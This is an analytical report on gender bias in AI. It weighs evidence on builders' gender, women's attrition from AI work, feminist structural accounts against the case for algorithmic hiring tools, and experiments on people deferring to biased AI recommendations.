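The best evidence that builders' sex affects which problems they work on comes from outside AI. In *Who do we invent for?*, published in *Science* in 2021, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson used software to analyse the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. If 10% of the men's patents had this focus, the women's share would be 13.5%. The researchers estimated that thousands of inventions for women were missing because so few women got to invent.

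Koning and colleagues couldn't assign inventors to teams at random, and some women may have gone into medical research because they already cared about women's health. But the pattern held across research areas and decades, so it doesn't just reflect women's concentration in a few fields. Women's reasons for choosing these problems also matter little to this argument, as long as having more women inventors leads to more inventions for women's health.

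The finding may apply better to founders of AI companies than to their engineers. A founder can decide to build a tool for diagnosing endometriosis, while an engineer usually works on what a manager assigns. Seo and Chung argue in *When AI Met Gender* that decisions about which work to automate are made largely without women, and that care work, especially unpaid care, attracts too little investment for AI to support it. This is part of a theoretical framework, not a measured effect. Investors of either sex might avoid unpaid care because nobody pays for it.

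### Who found the failures?

*Gender Shades* is the usual example of how builders' backgrounds affect which failures they notice. Joy Buolamwini has described how, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she found that face-detection software couldn't find her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, both Black women, later measured errors that three large companies had either missed or not published. A researcher whose face the software always detected would have had less reason to look for them.

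The example shows that personal experience can lead to a discovery, but not how often it does. Amazon's own team found the problem with its résumé scorer, and in 2002 the US government had reported lower face-recognition accuracy for women. Discoveries are also a misleading sample, because they leave out the failures that no one has noticed.

A survey of people who use AI at work suggests that women are modestly more likely than men to raise concerns about it. WomenTech Network reports that in March 2026 the campaign group Lean In found that 22% of women and 17% of men were likely to question the accuracy of AI's output, and that 22% of women and 16% of men were likely to raise ethical concerns. The survey is only weak evidence about AI developers, because these people use the systems and don't build them.

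### Noticing without authority

Buolamwini found the errors as an outsider who was free to publish. An employee who notices a similar problem needs a manager who will listen. Gebru later joined Google to help lead its team on the ethics of AI. In November 2020, managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She left in early December. She says the company fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Either way, a senior employee whose job was to study such risks didn't have the final say over publishing her own paper, let alone over releasing a product.

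The executive figures therefore matter more for decisions about releases than the overall share of women. Women could hold 27% of a company's AI jobs, yet none might be in the meeting where executives approve a product. Munarini (2025), in *Multi-stakeholder guidelines on how to address gender bias in AI systems*, similarly advises companies to look at who takes part in design and who leads, not just at how many women they have hired.

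Hiring a few women to catch bias can also put an unfair burden on them. If a firm has four Black women among its engineers and wants each of its 40 products reviewed by one of them, each woman gets ten extra reviews and her other colleagues get none. The reviews take time from the work that leads to promotion unless the firm counts them as part of the job. The firm also assumes that these women know how to find bias because of who they are. Cowgill and colleagues' results give little support for that assumption. In their experiment, the programmers who reduced the bias in skewed data were those who understood the technical guide.

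Munarini also recommends letting companies that buy an AI system see demographic information about the team that built it, so they can assess possible sources of bias. This could put pressure on employers, but it would be a poor way to assess a product, because the same mixed team would have produced a more biased model from the skewed data than from the representative data. A buyer would learn much more from the system's error rates for women and men.

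Comparing companies wouldn't settle the question either. If firms with more women in senior jobs release less biased products, the women may have caused the difference, or well-run firms may both promote women fairly and test their products properly. Women might also avoid or leave firms whose products they consider harmful, in which case the products would be affecting the workforce. Only something like Cowgill and colleagues' random assignment can separate these explanations, and companies are unlikely to assign executive jobs at random.

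### Why women leave AI work or never start

One explanation for the shortage of women in AI is that it begins before hiring, because too few women study the subject. Women earned 27% of US bachelor's degrees in AI software subjects in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, compared with nearly 60% of all degrees.

Education can't be the whole explanation. Women earned 36% of the master's degrees in those subjects but were only 26% of new AI hires in 2025. The comparison is inexact because companies also hire people who graduated years ago, and 67% of the master's graduates were not US residents and may have left the country. But European figures support the same conclusion. McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* found that women's graduation rates in science and technology are rising while their share of technology jobs falls. Across countries, it found no link between women's share of graduates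 and their share of the workforce. Germany's AI workforce has grown, but Interface reports that its gender gap widened by 4 percentage points in about a year.

Lack of interest in the technology is not a convincing explanation by itself. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of American women and 50% of men said they had used an AI chatbot, according to WomenTech Network. AI jobs also pay more, with a typical listed salary of about $177,000 in the United States, compared with $80,000 for other jobs.

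Some women may leave because colleagues judge their work less favourably. The World Economic Forum's *Women are seen as better coders than men* (2016) describes a study of about three million contributions to software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Project owners approved women's code more often than men's, but only when they couldn't tell that a woman had written it. The women chose whether to show their gender on their profiles, so those who showed it may have differed from those who didn't. Still, a lack of skill among the women can't easily explain the result.

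Women may also be judged more harshly than men for using AI. Seo and Chung cite a study in which British evaluators who saw identical CVs prepared with AI's help were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. Caring for children and relatives also leaves many women less time to learn new skills, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI.

AI systems could help keep women out of AI jobs. Lambrecht and Tucker's Facebook ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, and the language models in the PNAS experiment rated women slightly lower in mostly male occupations. If employers use such tools to fill AI jobs, bias in the tools could keep the workforce mostly male, even if the workforce didn't cause that bias. Nobody has measured how many women this has kept out of AI jobs.

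It is also hard to tell at what point companies lose the women they do hire. According to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, Europe has no data on who gets promoted to a first management job in technology, or on when women's careers tend to stall. A company should look at women's workload and how colleagues treat them if they leave before they are eligible for promotion, and at how it chooses its managers if they leave after being passed over.

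## Does the cause lie in the technology or in society?

Gender bias in AI has both technical and social causes, which reinforce each other. Feminist scholars argue that skewed data, careless design and a mostly male workforce all follow from who holds power and whose work society values. Two economists, a computer scientist and a legal scholar reply that people discriminate too, and that discrimination is easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a person. Experiments support parts of both arguments. They also show that the causes are hard to separate, because people tend to follow biased recommendations and their decisions can become the next system's training data.

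### How gender and technology shape each other

In *Feminist theories of technology*, Wajcman (2010) describes technology as both a source and a consequence of relations between women and men. By her account, engineering became a profession for white middle-class men in the late 19th century, and people increasingly used the word "technology" for the things engineers made. Skills associated with women, such as making textiles, no longer counted as technology. Women came to seem unsuited to machines, which helped to keep them out of engineering, so men went on deciding what engineers built. Wajcman notes that women are well represented among computer science students in Malaysia, which suggests that the link between men and computers is cultural.

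A new machine doesn't necessarily change these relations. One economist Wajcman discusses was puzzled to find no direct link between owning time-saving appliances and spending less time on housework. Wajcman explains that people still saw housework as central to being a wife and mother, and a washing machine didn't change that. She rejects both the radical feminists of the 1980s, who tended to see technology as a tool of male domination, and the "cyberfeminists" of the 1990s, who hoped the internet would free people from gender. In *Feminism confronts AI*, Wajcman and Young (2023) extend this work to AI and why women are still under-represented in building it.

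Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein make a similar argument about data in their book *Data Feminism* (2020). In the first chapter, *The Power Chapter*, they define power as "the current configuration of structural privilege and structural oppression". In other words, some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed the institutions everyone uses. They also describe a "privilege hazard", meaning that people whom institutions have always served well are poorly placed to notice when a system fails others.

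D'Ignazio and Klein draw on Safiya Noble, who studied Google's search results. She found that, as late as 2016, a search for "three Black teenagers" returned mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome stock photos. Her research began with a search for "black girls" whose first result was a pornographic site. Google had changed the results for that phrase by August 2012, but searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned pornography. Noble concludes that such results are part of how a search engine funded by advertising works, and that calling each one a glitch hides this.

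The sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the term "New Jim Code" for software that controls the lives of people of colour while appearing objective. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, the second chapter of *Data Feminism*, applies the term to a 1939 map of Detroit that marked all the city's Black neighbourhoods as high-risk for home loans, and to the COMPAS program that scores criminal defendants. Both use data about groups to decide what happens to individuals, and treat the results of past inequality as evidence about the future.

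These writers therefore object to the word "bias". A draft table from the book, reproduced in Data Smart Schools' *Data feminism introductory thoughts* (2019), contrasts "bias" with "oppression" and "fairness" with "equity". On this view, "bias" and "fairness" locate the problem in individuals or technical systems and leave the distribution of power unchallenged.

### What narrower explanations leave out

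If a model fails because it had too few examples of women, we still need to explain why the examples were missing. According to *The Power Chapter*, in 2018 the United States had no national system for tracking complications of pregnancy and childbirth, although it had long tracked hip replacements and heart attacks. Black women were over three times as likely as white women to die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. A developer who wanted to predict these complications would have had poor data, which no algorithm could have made up for. D'Ignazio and Klein argue that what institutions measure shows whom they value. The comparison isn't conclusive, since women have hip replacements and heart attacks too, but it raises the question of why institutions didn't collect the data, which a study of the finished model can't answer.

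ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS is famous for its findings on race, but the reporters also found that a woman with a high risk score was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a medium one. Women reoffend less often than men, and a judge who read the scores the same way for both could treat a woman as more dangerous than she was.

Julia Angwin, who led the investigation, told D'Ignazio and Klein that the story focused on race because criminologists had already written about the gender difference, and because she had long avoided stories about women for fear that editors would pigeonhole her. A purely technical account, in which the score needed recalibrating for women, wouldn't explain why a known flaw got so little attention.

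The structural account also helps to explain why systems built by different companies from different data have sometimes failed the same people. But a common cause is hard to demonstrate, and the systems in this report aren't all biased in the same direction. Most language models that judge job applicants slightly favour women on average. They also mark women down in mostly male jobs and men down in mostly female ones, which fits an account based on the division of labour much better than the claim that AI is simply hostile to women.

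### Which of its claims could be tested?

Some of these claims are specific enough to test. The privilege hazard predicts that women will be better than men at noticing harm to women. The experiment with about 400 programmers found no such difference in the code they wrote, but it tested only part of the claim.

Researchers could also test the claim about missing data. They could list health conditions, record how many people each one kills or disables, and check whether governments collect less data on those that mainly affect women. If the gap disappeared after accounting for each condition's severity and the cost of collecting data, the structural explanation would lose much of its support.

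Claims about whose work is valued are harder to test. Seo and Chung argue that AI neglects unpaid care, and they cite a prediction from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that AI is twice as likely to replace jobs in mostly female occupations. They attribute both patterns to the low value placed on women's work. That could be right, since managers might automate secretarial work because they regard it as mere support. But if both too little and too much automation count as evidence, the theory has to specify in advance which kinds of work AI will neglect and which it will replace. One test would be whether, among occupations with similar tasks and pay, employers use AI to replace workers more often where most of the workers are women.

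### The case for algorithms

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difficulty of proving that a person has discriminated. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about his reason. He may also not know it, because people often make choices automatically and invent the explanation afterwards. Nobody can rerun his decision with a man's name on the application to see whether the outcome changes.

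Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The "trainer" learns from past data and produces the "screener", which scores each new applicant. Reading the screener's code usually reveals little, but an investigator can run a paired audit on it. She can also examine what the trainer was told to predict and which data it received.

This lets investigators trace a gap to its sources. Suppose a tool for hiring salespeople recommends 50% of men and 35% of women. An investigator finds that it was trained to predict annual sales, which disadvantages people who took leave or worked part-time. She retrains it to predict sales per hour, and it now recommends 41% of women and still 50% of men. She then adds experience from part-time jobs, which the tool had ignored, and the figure for women rises to 44%. Of the original 15-point gap, 6 points came from the choice of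 target and 3 from the missing information. The other 6 may reflect a real difference in the applicants' experience.

Kleinberg and colleagues would attribute those last 6 points to disadvantages outside the decision, for which the law may not hold the employer responsible. D'Ignazio and Klein, however, treat those disadvantages as the main subject and think an investigation should look beyond the tool to examine them.

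Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that hiding a trait from an algorithm can preserve bias in the data. If teachers write weaker recommendations for equally able students from one racial group, only an algorithm that is given the students' race can correct for letters that understate how well they will do. The same reasoning applies to gender in COMPAS, where a model that included defendants' sex could have corrected women's scores.

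Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on access to records. Without rules requiring companies to store their data and design choices, they say, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. In the Workday case, a judge ruled that the company could withhold its bias-testing data. ProPublica had to assemble its own records of about 10,000 defendants to examine COMPAS.

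### Are people more biased than the software?

Whether women would be better off with a human recruiter than with an AI tool depends on how the recruiter would treat them. In the review of 169 field experiments, women received 4% more positive responses than men. This suggests that, on average, employers have little bias against women for a tool to remove at the first stage of hiring. But the average can hide opposite biases in different jobs, and the experiments did not measure pay or promotion.

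*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reviews studies that compare human and automated judgements. In one of them, by Avery and colleagues (2024), people evaluating applicants for technology jobs scored women lower than men when they could see the names. The gap disappeared when the names were hidden, and also when evaluators saw both the names and an AI's scores. Pisanelli (2022) found that automated résumé screening reduced the gender gap in shortlisting by 43 percentage points. That is far larger than the differences in most field experiments, so the figure probably does not generalise to other employers.

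Other software, such as Amazon's résumé scorer, has disadvantaged women, but that doesn't show how the recruiters it might replace would have treated the same applicants.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best evidence comes from courts. In a simulation of pretrial decisions in New York, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could, in principle, have let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have gained most, because they made up nine in ten of those in jail. The gain came from better predictions, without any rule about fairness. This is a strong argument for comparing a tool with the people it would replace instead of with perfection. But the simulation is about judges, and it doesn't show that an employer would use better predictions to treat women more fairly.

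### Following biased advice

People and software often decide together, and the software's bias can influence people's choices. In a University of Washington experiment, reviewers adopted a simulated AI's racial bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people 1,526 hiring tasks in total, across 16 occupations. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The main résumés used work histories that other people had rated as similarly strong.

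Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI recommended both groups equally. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so even when the AI's preferences contradicted common stereotypes, for example by recommending non-white candidates for high-status jobs. This suggests that they were deferring to the AI and not just using it to justify prejudices they already had. In some conditions, the AI's bias affected even people who considered its recommendations poor or unimportant.

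Participants who took an Implicit Association Test before choosing were 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. This result is more encouraging than that of the programming experiment, where a reminder about bias mostly improved accuracy. People may have more opportunity to reconsider when they review individual candidates than when they write a program.

The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be in a real office. When candidates are about equally good, people lose nothing by following a recommendation, which may be their only reason to prefer one candidate to another. Every candidate also had a man's name, so the experiment didn't test gender bias. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings conflict on whether people amplify or reduce AI bias.

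Deference to AI could also help women. In Avery and colleagues' study, evaluators who received an AI's scores stopped marking women down. If people tend to follow the software, they will spread its biases, but a fair tool could correct some of their own bias.

### Who applies when AI does the judging?

A hiring tool can also affect people before it evaluates their applications. Irlenbusch and colleagues asked 1,191 people in Britain to write short applications about their ability at a maths task, and then to decide whether to compete for a "job". Participants were placed in groups of four. The top-ranked applicant in each group earned £16 and other applicants earned nothing, while anyone who stayed out earned a guaranteed £4. Someone who cares only about average earnings should therefore apply if their chance of winning is above 25% (4 ÷ 16).

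Every participant made this choice four times, once for each way of judging the applications. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o. In an earlier round, participants had chosen between steady pay and a tournament, which identified those who liked to compete.

| Share who applied | Human alone | Human, advised by AI | AI, advised by human | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 33.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
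| All men | 33.1% | 32.4% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| Non-competitive women | 23.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Non-competitive men | 20.3% | 20.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Competitive women | 55.4% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

Both women and men were less likely to apply when AI alone judged applicants. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe the effect as stronger for women, whose application rate fell by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for men. But their significance tests imply a standard error of about 2.4 points for this 1.4-point difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference would also have had little effect on the share of women among applicants, which was 49.7% when applying to a human and 48.6% when applying to the AI.

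Among people who disliked competing, men withdrew about as much as women when AI judged alone. When a human made the decision with AI advice, the men applied as often as before, but the women's application rate still fell by about 3.5 points, a drop that is only weakly significant. If the drop is real, keeping a human in charge reassures some men more than it reassures women.

Staying out was also a mistake for many non-competitive women. GPT-4o gave them the best evaluations of any group, yet fewer than one in five applied when it was the judge. Competitive men kept applying whoever judged them, though in most conditions those who applied were not significantly more likely to win than those who stayed out. Telling participants whether the judge would know their gender made no significant difference.

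Avery and colleagues' field study found the opposite effect on women. Telling candidates for technology jobs that AI would assess them could more than double women's share of the top applicants. The women thought AI would be less prejudiced than a human recruiter. In the British experiment, women and men applied at almost the same rate when a human judged, so there was almost no gap for AI to close. Women's response may therefore depend on how they expect people in that field to treat them, a social fact that changing the software would not quickly alter.

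### How decisions become data

Seo and Chung describe a "vicious cycle" in which AI learns gender bias from existing data, amplifies it and adds it to the data that later systems learn from. They don't measure this cycle. Whether the bias grows depends on how closely each model copies past decisions and on what people do with its recommendations.

Suppose recruiters accept 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 equally qualified women, a gap of 6 percentage points. A company trains a model on those decisions. The next year, reviewers follow the model in 80% of cases and decide the other 20% themselves. The company then trains a new model on that year's decisions, and so on. If f is the share of cases in which reviewers follow the model, m is the amount by which the model multiplies the gap in its training data, and h is the gap in the reviewers' own choices, then:

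next gap = f × m × current gap + (1 − f) × h

If the model copies the gap exactly (m = 1) and new reviewers treat women and men equally (h = 0), the gap in the first year with the model is 0.8 × 1 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 points. The table continues this calculation for three years and compares the results with other cases.

| | Before the model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies the gap, reviewers are fair | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
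| Model copies the gap, reviewers are still biased | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Model enlarges the gap by a quarter, reviewers are fair | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Model enlarges the gap by a quarter, reviewers are still biased | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The gap grows in only one of these cases, so a vicious cycle is possible but not inevitable. The gap may more often persist than grow. In the third row, everyone who discriminated has left the company, but women are still at the same disadvantage three years later. Even a model that only copied past decisions would preserve the gap indefinitely if reviewers always followed it.

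This supports the structural claim that inequality can persist after people stop intending to discriminate. It also supports Kleinberg and colleagues' case for keeping records. A company can estimate all three quantities if it stores its training data, its model's recommendations and the cases where reviewers overrule them. It can then break the cycle, for example by correcting the model or training it on a better measure than past acceptances.

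Records of hiring decisions leave out the women who saw how an employer chose candidates and never applied. If the tool treated the women who did apply fairly, an audit of applicants would show nothing wrong.

### What each account would change

Kleinberg and colleagues want to regulate the people who build algorithms. Developers would have to keep the training data and document what the model predicts, so that courts could examine those choices. In return, the law might allow a model to use traits such as race or sex where this corrects a bias in the data. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers behind the Washington experiment propose both public funding to assess AI's effects and rules that cover unintentional harm.

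Proponents of the structural account want changes that begin before anyone builds a model. Wajcman wants women involved throughout the design of technology, partly because nobody can fully specify in advance what would make a system inclusive. D'Ignazio and Klein want people to collect data that institutions have neglected, as young Black residents of Detroit did around 1970 when they mapped where white commuters' cars had killed children. They value audits but warn that powerful institutions can always demand more proof. ProPublica's audit prompted New York City to set up a task force on its algorithms, though a task force can only recommend changes.

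Many of these proposals are compatible. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) calls for testing systems before release, which would be far easier with the records that Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to keep. Better records of childbirth would make it possible to build a useful model of its complications, and an audit could then check whether the model worked as well for Black women as for white women. For the salesperson tool, an investigation could show how much of the gap the employer can fix by changing the software and how much would require changes to training, parental leave or childcare.

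They disagree most about who should control the technology. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that a few companies have captured AI research and direct it towards profit. Their example is software that landlords use to screen tenants. Even if an audit showed that it treated women and men equally, landlords would still know a great deal about their tenants, while tenants would have no similar tool to find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Klein and D'Ignazio would build that tool.
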